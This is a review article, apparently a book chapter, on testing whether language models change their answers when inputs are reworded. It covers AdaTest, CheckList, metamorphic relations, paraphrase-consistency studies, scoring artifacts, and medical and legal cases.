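Ribeiro and Lundberg asked ten experts to find as many failures as they could in eight-minute sessions with either AdaTest or CheckList. The experts found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. In a second study, 24 people without technical training looked for harmless political statements that a commercial filter would label toxic. They found about ten times as many per minute with AdaTest as with an interface that showed the filter's label while they typed. Participants always used AdaTest second,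 after some practice, but the researchers estimate that practice could account for at most a 2.5-fold improvement.

The second study also shows that the results depend on who judges the tests. Participants wrote statements for their own political side and for the other side. Additional raters from the side each statement was written for said whether they might post it themselves. They accepted statements written by members of their own side about twice as often as those written by outsiders.

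### Testing again after the repair

AdaTest repairs a model by fine-tuning it on the failed tests, mixed with original training data. The tester then searches for failures again, a step that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin did not report.

The second search matters because a repair can teach the model a shortcut. One sentiment model rated neutral statements about immigration, such as "I am an undocumented new hire", as negative. After fine-tuning, it often rated statements about immigration as neutral even when they weren't, such as "I oppose the Muslim ban". The next round of testing exposed this, and the tester added both neutral and non-neutral examples.

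Ribeiro and Lundberg compared these repeated repairs with a single round of training on CheckList examples. Each method repaired six topics per task. PAWS and DynaSent are harder test sets from other sources:

| Accuracy | Before repair | After training on CheckList examples | After repair with AdaTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate questions, ordinary test | 91.9% | 91.0% | 91.1% |
| Duplicate questions, PAWS | 44.4% | 32.9% | 53.8% |
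| Sentiment, ordinary test | 76.8% | 76.3% | 75.8% |
| Sentiment, DynaSent | 62.0% | 63.0% | 67.0% |

The two repairs of the duplicate-question model look equally good on the ordinary tests, but results on PAWS show that the CheckList examples damaged the model and AdaTest's repair improved it. Stable accuracy on ordinary data is therefore weak evidence that a repair did no harm. The CheckList examples also often made the model fail on topics it had previously handled, which AdaTest's repairs very rarely did.

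AdaTest's examples were more varied, which may explain part of its advantage. But models trained only on its first round of examples also tended to develop new bugs in other topics, which supports repeated testing as the explanation. Repeated testing still can't guarantee that a repair causes no new bugs, because the tester may never check the topic where one appears.

### A rewrite rule is a metamorphic relation

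Well before neural language models, software engineers had a way to test programs without knowing the correct output. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) traces this method, called metamorphic testing, to a 1998 report by Chen, Cheung and Yiu. For example, a tester who doesn't know the square of 7,319 can still test a squaring program by running it on 7,319 and −7,319. If the results differ, the program has a bug.

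A metamorphic relation states what should happen to the output when the input changes in a given way. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as an implication. For two inputs,

Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂)).

If the inputs stand in relation Rᵢ, the outputs must stand in relation Rₒ. A SEAR r fits this form exactly:

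x₂ = r(x₁) and SemEq(x₁, x₂) = 1 ⇒ f(x₁) = f(x₂).

The expected effect is "no change", so every semantically equivalent adversary that the rule produces violates the relation. CheckList's invariance tests also require no change, while its directional tests require a particular change. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge metamorphic testing as their inspiration for both. Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations for language tasks from 44 papers, including repeating a question mark, the change that made BiDAF's answer about the Rhine wrong.

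Metamorphic testers usually report a failure rate, the share of altered inputs that violate the relation. For the same behaviour, this can be far higher than the flip rate, the share of all the model's correct answers that a rule changes. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a rule applies to 100 of the questions, 80 of which the model answered correctly. If the rule changes 8 of the right answers and 4 of the wrong ones, the flip rate is 8/800, or 1%, while the failure rate is 12/100, or 12%.

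### What 36 relations found in language models

Cho and colleagues implemented 36 of their 191 relations and used them to test GPT-4, Llama 3.1 (70 billion weights), and Hermes 2, all older than today's leading models. They used one benchmark for each of four tasks: answering questions about a text, entailment, sentiment analysis, and relation extraction (naming how two things in a text are related).

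*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) describes the program that runs the tests. The program takes a model, a list of unlabelled texts, the instructions for a task and a choice of relations, and lists the pairs of inputs on which the model failed. In one example, GPT-4o received a statement that the area where a glacier forms is called a cirque, then a question about features that glaciers form. It correctly replied that the answer was unknown, but answered "cirque" when the program added extra spaces.

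Across about 561,000 tests, the models violated the relations 18% of the time. GPT-4 had the lowest rate, at 14%, and Hermes 2 the highest, at 21%. The relations differed much more than the models did:

| Change to the input | Expected effect on the output | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Swap two things with a one-way relation | Opposite relation | 80% |
| Remove keywords | Different | 39% |
| Add a negation | Different | 27% |
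| Add keyboard mistakes | Same | 21% |
| Put nouns and adjectives in capitals | Stronger sentiment | 21% |
| Replace words with synonyms | Same | 19% |
| Insert words | Same | 17% |
| Paraphrase | Same | 17% |
| Add spaces | Same | 12% |
| No change at all | Same | 10% |

The relations at the top expect the output to change. If a text names Anna as Ben's mother, for example, swapping the two names should also swap parent and child in the output. A model that gives the same answer shows overstability, which SEARs cannot reveal. Cho and colleagues single out this swap, word insertion and capitalization as relations that produce many failures and few false alarms.

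The bottom row makes the 18% average harder to interpret. Even when the models received the same input twice, the program reported a failure one time in ten, so the edit probably didn't cause some of the failures under other relations. Cho and colleagues ran all the failed tests nine more times, and 62% failed in at least six of the ten runs. They conclude that randomness is not a major concern, but only 28% failed every time. A tester should at least repeat the original input before attributing a failure to the rewording.

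The researchers also checked more than 900 reported failures by hand and judged 62% to be real. The false alarm rate ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and task. The most common cause was a faulty edit, such as misspelling "capital" as "apitpul" in a question about Chile. Other false alarms came from the similarity score used to compare answers, which sometimes failed to match two answers that both meant "unknown". In relation extraction, two different answers can both be correct, such as "son" and "successor" for how Charles II was related to Charles I.

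Even if answers are compared perfectly, a test works only if its relation is right for the task. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which Chen co-wrote, surveys 93 studies. It gives the example that replacing "good" with "excellent" should not change a film's sentiment label. This works if the only labels are positive, neutral and negative, but if the model gives a score, "excellent" should probably raise it.

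The benchmarks had recorded answers, so Cho and colleagues could also check whether the model's original answers were correct. In about 27% of the tests, the original answer was wrong but the model still satisfied the relation, so the metamorphic test missed the mistake. In another 11%, the original answer was right but the relation failed, so a conventional test of that answer would have found nothing.

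### Choosing the edit by explaining the prediction

A prewritten relation doesn't specify which word in a text to change. In *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, Chen and Besenk (2026) chose the word by estimating how much each one influenced the prediction. Their most effective method, occlusion, hides one word at a time and measures how far the model's score falls. A language model then removes the most influential word or replaces it with a weaker one, turning "superb" acting into "good" acting. In a second type of edit, it inserts a distracting word.

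Each edited text had to pass a two-way entailment check and could be only so much less natural than the original. Deleting the most influential word changed 17.57% of the film-review predictions made by DistilBERT, a small relative of BERT, but only 1.71% remained as verified failures after the checks.

Chen and Besenk tested four small classifiers on three datasets and report 2.3 times as many verified failures as with simpler methods. Most of this gain seems to come from the rewriting, not from the explanations used to choose words. Having a language model rewrite the text instead of deleting the chosen word raised the share of edits that produced a verified failure from 1.48% to 4.27%. Choosing the word by occlusion instead of at random raised it only from 3.91% to 4.63%. For inserted words, occlusion made no reliable difference.

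The word "verified" also needs some caution. The threshold for entailment was only 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the paper's own examples, which changes "a fresh perspective" to "a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective", passes both checks. In a human review, 94.7% of the edits that passed the entailment check kept their original label, but the remaining 5.3% is about as large as the failure rates.

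Some of the failures were still informative. A news classifier changed its category for a headline about European stocks when the edit removed "(AFP)", the news agency. Classifiers of software reports often relied on the word "bug", even when the rest of the report clearly described an error.

### Searched rules and prewritten tests compared

| Approach | Coverage | Human effort | False alarms | Surprise findings |
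|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEARs | Rewordings that break one model | Minutes to judge a list of rules | Common until people reject the bad rules | Likely |
| CheckList | Any capability, on any model | Hours to write tests, little to reuse them | Depend on the author's care | Limited to what the author thought to test |
| AdaTest | Any topic the tester chooses | Constant steering and judging | Depend on one person's judgment | Likely within the chosen topics |
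| LLMORPH | Many tasks and models | Writing relations, then checking failures | 38% of the failures checked | Limited to the chosen relations |
| Explanation-guided edits | Influential words in one classifier | Little | About 5% of edits that passed the meaning check | Possible |

The main advantage of prewritten tests is broader coverage, since they can also check whether a model notices a change in meaning. But they can miss serious failures that nobody thought to test for. CheckList's tests of clear praise and negated praise found failure rates of just 4% and 0% in Microsoft's service. Participants using AdaTest then found many failures on the same topics. For example, the service correctly rated "I really liked this place" as positive but rated "I really like this place" as neutral. The 2018 search had found a similar fault in another classifier with the rule (is → was), without anyone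 having to suspect that tense mattered.

The approaches also require human work at different stages. Terragni calls writing a relation a one-time investment, because a program can apply it to millions of texts, and he recommends rerunning the tests whenever the model or its instructions change. But nearly four in ten reported failures are false, so someone still has to read a sample of them. With SEARs, a person judges each rule once, before anyone counts the flips.

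A developer can search one model for rewrite rules, have people review them, and add the accepted ones to a test suite for later models. Zheng and colleagues describe a more automated version, in which language models propose relations from documentation or code and then help write the tests.

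## Do large language models still change their answers when a question is reworded?

They do, although this often doesn't show in a model's average accuracy. *Same Question, Different Answers* tested 13 models on four benchmarks. SimpleQA asks short factual questions, TruthfulQA asks questions that invite common misconceptions, and GSM8K and MATH-500 contain maths problems. Four of the models came from OpenAI, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, and the other nine were open models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights.

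GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases and judged whether they kept the meaning, before the entailment check described earlier. The tested models used deterministic decoding, always picking the most probable next token, so the same input should always produce the same answer. Deterministic decoding is meant to rule out the changes that Cho and colleagues had seen when they repeated an input exactly.

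### Stable averages and unstable answers

A model's average accuracy over the paraphrases was usually within 5 points of its accuracy on the original questions, and never more than 7.3 points away. An invented example with 100 questions shows why such a small difference doesn't prove that the answers are stable:

| | Right after rewording | Wrong after rewording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right originally | 62 | 8 | 70 |
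| Wrong originally | 7 | 23 | 30 |
| Total | 69 | 31 | 100 |

Accuracy falls only from 70% to 69%, but 15 answers change between right and wrong. Eight of the 70 originally correct answers become wrong, a flip rate of 11.4%.

To find such changes, the researchers labelled every answer as correct or incorrect, with a third label, "not attempted", for the factual questions. They then compared the label for the original wording with the most common label across all versions of the question. These two labels differed on up to 23% of questions, and the label varied between versions on up to 47%.

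Both maximums come from small models, and they don't always mean that a right answer became wrong. The smallest Qwen 3 model, with 0.6 billion weights, did switch between right and wrong answers on 23% of the MATH-500 problems. The labels for the version with 1.7 billion weights also changed on 23% of TruthfulQA questions, but its accuracy stayed at 16.9%. The published rates imply that, out of 385 questions, it lost 22 right answers and gained 22 others. Those 44 changes make up half of the 23%, and the rest were between a wrong answer and no answer. On SimpleQA, the same model's labels conflicted on 47% of questions, but it answered only about 1% correctly, so nearly all of those conflicts were also between a wrong answer and no answer.

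GPT-4.1, the most accurate model on both factual benchmarks, was steadier:

| Benchmark | Accuracy on original wording | Average accuracy on paraphrases | Correct on every version | Correct answers that most paraphrases made wrong or unattempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 38.3% | 37.4% | 25.0% | 11.3% |
| TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 73.7% | 58.5% | 5.8% |
| GSM8K | 94.0% | 89.7% | 70.0% | 1.9% |
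| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 90.5% | 84.6% | 4.4% |

The last two columns show how much the results depend on the definition of a failure. The "every version" column excludes a question if the model fails on even one paraphrase, much as one damaging rewrite was enough in the 2018 search. The last column counts a failure only if the most common label changes.

A third measure is closer to what users experience. If P(l) is the share of a question's versions that receive label l, then

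chance that two randomly chosen versions get different labels = 1 − Σ P(l)².

If a model answers eight of ten versions of a question correctly, the chance that two versions picked independently at random get different outcomes, one right and one wrong, is 1 − (0.64 + 0.04) = 32%. For GPT-4.1, this chance averaged 14% on SimpleQA, 10% on TruthfulQA and 8% on GSM8K. The GSM8K figure means that two people who worded the same maths problem differently would get different outcomes about one time in twelve.

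The GSM8K figures are probably too pessimistic, because some of the paraphrases were faulty. Human reviewers accepted 92.4% of the GSM8K pairs they saw, and each question had an average of 8.4 paraphrases. If faults occurred independently, the chance that all of a question's paraphrases were sound would be 0.924^8.4, or about 51%. Roughly half the questions would have at least one faulty paraphrase, which could turn a correct answer into an apparent failure.

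The researchers repeated the GSM8K analysis using only the paraphrases that both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5 accepted. The share of questions on which a model's usual label differed from its original one fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, but stayed at about 12.7% for GPT-3.5. Faulty paraphrases therefore seem to explain a good part of the strongest models' apparent instability on this benchmark, but very little of the weaker models'.

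Larger models were generally more consistent. The researchers also ran the six Qwen 3 models with and without long reasoning before the answer, and report that reasoning improved consistency on average. But on SimpleQA, four of the six models had more mismatches with reasoning, and the largest model's rate rose from 15.0% to 20.5%. Reasoning can help a model work out a sum, but it may do little to help it recall an obscure fact.

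Models often answer a paraphrase correctly after getting the original question wrong. Memorisation of the wording of public benchmarks, a common explanation for failures under paraphrase, can't easily explain this, although it could explain why a model fails when the wording changes.

### Asking the model to paraphrase first

If some wordings produce the right answer and others don't, a model might do better by considering several at once. *Same Question, Different Answers* tested this idea under the name self-paraphrasing. The prompt tells the model to write several paraphrases of the question, use them to understand what the user wants, and then give a single answer. Six of the seven models tested on part of SimpleQA gave more correct answers this way, but the gains were between 0.6 and 3.1 points, and most came with many more wrong answers. These are five of the seven:

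| Model | Correct, before → after | Incorrect, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 4.0% → 5.8% | 39.2% → 54.0% |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion weights | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% |

With self-paraphrasing, GPT-3.5 gave 3 more correct answers per 100 questions but also 29 more wrong ones, because it attempted many questions it had previously declined. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 19% to 15%. GPT-4.1's gain is more convincing, since its wrong answers hardly increased. GPT-4o instead attempted fewer questions. The experiment measured only correctness, so it doesn't show whether self-paraphrasing makes a model's answers more consistent when a user rewords the question.

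### The small edits that the test left out

The researchers discarded any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original, to avoid trivial rewrites. This excludes most of the edits that SEARs make. "Which type of road sign is shown?" shares six of its seven words (86%) with "What type of road sign is shown?" "What colour is the tray?" shares four of its five words with "What color is the tray?", which is exactly 80%, so the filter would reject it too. The results therefore can't show whether large language models still have the faults that Ribeiro and colleagues found in 2018.

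No one chose the paraphrases to fool a particular model, so a search for semantically equivalent adversaries would probably find more failures on the same questions.

The models are also dated. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and has since released GPT-5 and newer generations. Larger and more accurate models tended to be more consistent in this study, so newer models may well do better, but that has to be measured.

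### A null result on models from 2026

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) reports a rewording test on newer models, run as a check on the paper's main results. Those results concern how models choose between helping a person or animal in little danger and saving an object about to be damaged. In one prompt, a healthy dog is standing in five centimetres of clean water when an e-book reader falls in, and the model has to say which it would deal with first.

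Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote each of the 285 prompts once. Two other models then judged whether the rewrite kept the meaning, kept every constraint, read naturally and made a real change to the wording. A rewrite that failed any test with either judge was out, which left 262. Four models answered each accepted version four times. The table shows how often they chose the person or animal:

| Model | Original prompts | Paraphrases | Change in points, with 95% interval |
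|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7% | 11.7% | −3.0 (−6.3 to +0.3) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.4% | 19.5% | +2.1 (−4.8 to +9.1) |
| Kimi K3 | 16.7% | 15.7% | −1.1 (−5.6 to +3.8) |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.6% | 73.0% | −5.6 (−22.3 to +9.8) |

Every interval includes zero, so Li and colleagues found no statistically reliable shift. This is useful evidence that careful rewording doesn't push these models strongly towards one choice. It is much weaker evidence that individual answers stay the same, because they compared overall rates, which can hide changes in opposite directions, just as average accuracy can. The intervals are also wide. Jev's includes a fall of 22 points, partly because the 262 prompts come from only 34 basic scenarios and so provide less independent evidence than 262 unrelated prompts would. Li and colleagues claim robustness only to the rewrites they tested.

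The small average losses that Romanou and colleagues found under paraphrase point the same way.

### Is the instability in the model or in the scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers mark answers. A program that looks for an exact phrase will reject a correct answer in different words. If the recorded answer is "the United States" and a reworded instruction leads the model to write "America", the program marks the answer wrong. Another common method compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed options, without checking its written answer.

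One study tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and marked most of the answers both by the usual automatic rules and with a language-model judge. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under the usual rules. The standard deviation was 28 points under these rules and half a point with the judge. The ranking of the four open models was also more stable with the judge, as the average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

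The problem is rigid marking, since a good set of automatic rules can work as well as a judge. For maths answers, Hua and colleagues used software that recognises equivalent expressions, and the rankings were then almost equally stable under both methods (0.96).

This is a strong argument against studies that rely on rigid scoring and report large swings in average accuracy, but it weakens the evidence about individual questions less. Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all correct or all incorrect. They present this as a sign of stability, but on the other 27% the model was right with some templates and wrong with others. Such questions made up 12% of those from SimpleQA and 48% of those from GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. The templates changed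 only the instructions and the answer format, not the question itself.

Rigid marking can't explain the results of *Same Question, Different Answers* either. For the factual questions, four language models judged each answer, and a label counted only if at least three agreed, including the two stronger ones. For maths, equivalent numbers such as 0.25 and 1/4 counted as the same answer. A correct answer in unusual words should therefore rarely cause a flip, though judges still make mistakes, and a mistake on one version of a question will look like a flip.

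### Word patterns in 132,000 prompts

In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) looked for word patterns behind the instability, which a developer can't identify from a count of changed answers. They took 12,000 instructions for tasks such as programming, creative writing and maths, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write ten variants of each, making 132,000 prompts including the originals. Qwen-plus answered them all, and Grok-4-fast scored the answers from 1 to 100 for accuracy, relevance and other qualities.

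For each instruction they calculated the average score over its 11 versions and the standard deviation, which measures how much the scores varied. The two were closely related:

average score ≈ 93.6 − 1.083 × standard deviation.

The standard deviation accounted for 70% of the differences in average score. Xie and colleagues call this a scaling law, but some of the relationship follows from the arithmetic. If all 11 versions score 95, the standard deviation is zero. If one version drops to 40, the average falls to 90 and the standard deviation rises to about 16. The two numbers would therefore be related even if quality and stability had no deeper connection.

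The researchers next selected the instructions with above-median scores and below-median variation. They searched this group for words and short phrases that were unusually common compared with the rest. Technical terms such as "algorithm" and "protocol" stood out, as did explicit directions such as "compare and contrast" and "step-by-step explanation".

These patterns are not yet rules like SEARs, because they don't specify a replacement. They only show what stable prompts have in common, and the words may not cause the stability. For instance, "algorithm" appears in programming tasks, which may produce steadier answers for other reasons.

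The closest thing to a rule is the advice to replace a vague phrase with a precise one, such as "Check the inputs" with "Validate function parameters". But the second phrase is a narrower request, so the replacement doesn't preserve meaning. The same objection applies to many of the variants. Of the five ways of rewriting, one introduced ambiguity with words such as "roughly", one added unrelated background, and one added typos. Some of the variation in scores may therefore be a reasonable response to a different or less clear request rather than oversensitivity.

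The advice can still help people who write prompts. Xie and colleagues built a program that automatically adds technical terms and explicit directions to a prompt. On code generation, it reduced the variation in scores by 40.7% without lowering the average. A developer could run such a program on users' prompts before they reach the model, provided the users would accept the more specific request. This removes the vague wording but doesn't make the model any better at handling it.

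### Medical diagnoses and the meaning of contracts

A doctor may write "heart attack" or "myocardial infarction" and mean the same thing. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) tested whether such choices of wording change the answers of 16 open models, some general and some trained specifically on medicine. They generated ten candidate rewordings for each of 200 multiple-choice medical questions. They then checked that the original and the rewording each implied the other (two-way entailment), to catch changes such as "patient has chest pain" to "patient denies chest pain". After that, they filtered the rewordings further with a language-model judge and an audit by a clinician.

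Medical training didn't reliably make the models more stable. Several of the medical models were among the most robust, but some general models were competitive with them. A hospital therefore can't assume that a medical model will remain stable across its doctors' different ways of writing.

The model's confidence is not a reliable warning sign either. Alkaeed and colleagues found that changes in confidence were only weakly related to changes in the answer, and many models remained overconfident even when they were inaccurate or unstable. A doctor who sees one confident answer cannot tell that rewording the question would have changed it.

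In law, the wording of a question put to a language model can become part of the dispute. American judges often ask how an ordinary speaker would understand a term in a law or contract. In a case about whether a contractor's insurance for "landscaping" covered the installation of an in-ground trampoline, Judge Kevin Newsom asked language models. He argued that they could help show how ordinary people use words because their training data covers such a wide range of writing.

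In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) gave 14 open models and GPT-4 138 insurance scenarios and asked whether the policy covered the loss, using nine forms of the question. One form asked for "yes or no" and another for "no or yes". Others listed the two answers as options, or asked whether the person was *not* covered. Slight changes of format sometimes led to completely different conclusions.

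Not all nine forms are paraphrases. "Is John covered?" and "Is John not covered?" should receive opposite answers, so the test covers negation as well as oversensitivity. Reversing the order of "yes or no" is a better test of oversensitivity alone, because the meaning stays the same. Purushothama and colleagues also cite earlier work by Choi, who generated 2,000 paraphrases for each of five legal questions and found considerable sensitivity to wording.

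Questions about ordinary meaning have no official correct answers, so nobody can say whether rewording made a model's answer wrong. The researchers instead compared the models' answers with the judgments of 1,338 American English speakers and found at best a moderate correlation. The instability is still a problem, because a lawyer could try several wordings and show the court only the one that helped their client.

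### What counts as a flip when the output is free text?

BiDAF picked out a stretch of a paragraph, and the film-review classifier returned one of two labels, so a program could easily check whether a prediction had changed. A large language model may answer the same question with "1,230 km", "about 1,230 kilometres" or a paragraph on the Rhine's geography. A tester has to decide which differences matter and then turn each answer into a label that a program can compare.

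Whether a changed answer is counted depends on how answers are labelled. For maths problems, *Same Question, Different Answers* used two methods. One labels answers only as right or wrong, while the other treats every different number as a different answer. If the correct answer is 20 and a rewording changes the model's answer from 12 to 15, only the second method records a change. This isn't a flip under the 2018 definition, because the original answer was already wrong, but it still shows that the wording affected the model. The second method also works when the correct answer is unknown.

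For decisions without a correct answer, Li and colleagues had two language models separately identify the first action that each response commits to. Other models or people settled disagreements. The two judges agreed on 99% of responses from models accessed over the internet, but on only 84% of responses from the Qwen models that the researchers ran themselves. Disagreement on 16% of responses would hide the effect of a rule that flips 1% to 4% of answers, so a tester needs to check the judges on a sample before trusting small differences.

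Answers can also change when the wording stays the same, because chat systems often choose among probable tokens at random. In Li and colleagues' main test, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.3 Flash and Kimi K3 each switched between the two choices on more than a third of the prompts when given the same prompt four times.

If a model answers the original question correctly with probability p and the reworded one with probability q, then asking each once produces an apparent flip with probability

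p × (1 − q).

Suppose a model has a 0.8 probability of answering correctly whether it gets the original question or the reworded one, so the wording makes no difference. The tester will still see a right answer followed by a wrong one in 16% of cases. To distinguish this from oversensitivity, the tester has to ask each version many times and compare how often the model answers each correctly.

Deterministic decoding removes the need to ask each question repeatedly, but it can exaggerate the effect of wording. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 51% and a wrong one 49%, a rewording that reverses these numbers will flip the deterministic answer. With random sampling, users would hardly notice the change, because they would get the right answer about half the time with either wording.

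The tester also has to start a new conversation for each version. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (He, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) gave reworded questions as follow-ups in the same conversation, introduced by phrases such as "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong". The accuracy of Claude 3.5 Haiku on maths questions fell by an average of 15.7 points across three such phrases, and "You are wrong" lowered it most. Repeating the same question to Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its accuracy by no more than 2.8 points. In this setting a changed answer may be a response to the user's apparent doubt, so it can't be attributed to the new wording alone.

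### Who can repair the model?

Ribeiro and colleagues could retrain their models in full. A developer who uses a commercial language model usually can't, because the company that made it holds the weights and the training data. The developer can report the fault, but the company decides whether to fix it. Developers have more ways to repair open models, such as fine-tuning them on paraphrases, as *Hallucination-R1* did.

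A developer without access to the weights can still change the model's input. If reviewers have accepted a rule such as (What NOUN → Which NOUN), and the model does worse on "Which" questions, a small program could change "Which" back to "What" before the question reaches the model. This would work only for faults that someone has already found and that a simple replacement can safely reverse.

A more general option is to ask several paraphrases of each question and return the most common answer. *Same Question, Different Answers* suggests that this wouldn't make GPT-4.1 more accurate. Taking the most common label across versions changed its accuracy by between −3.5 and +0.1 points, depending on the benchmark. The final answer might depend less on the user's wording, but with eight paraphrases the developer would pay for about nine answers instead of one.
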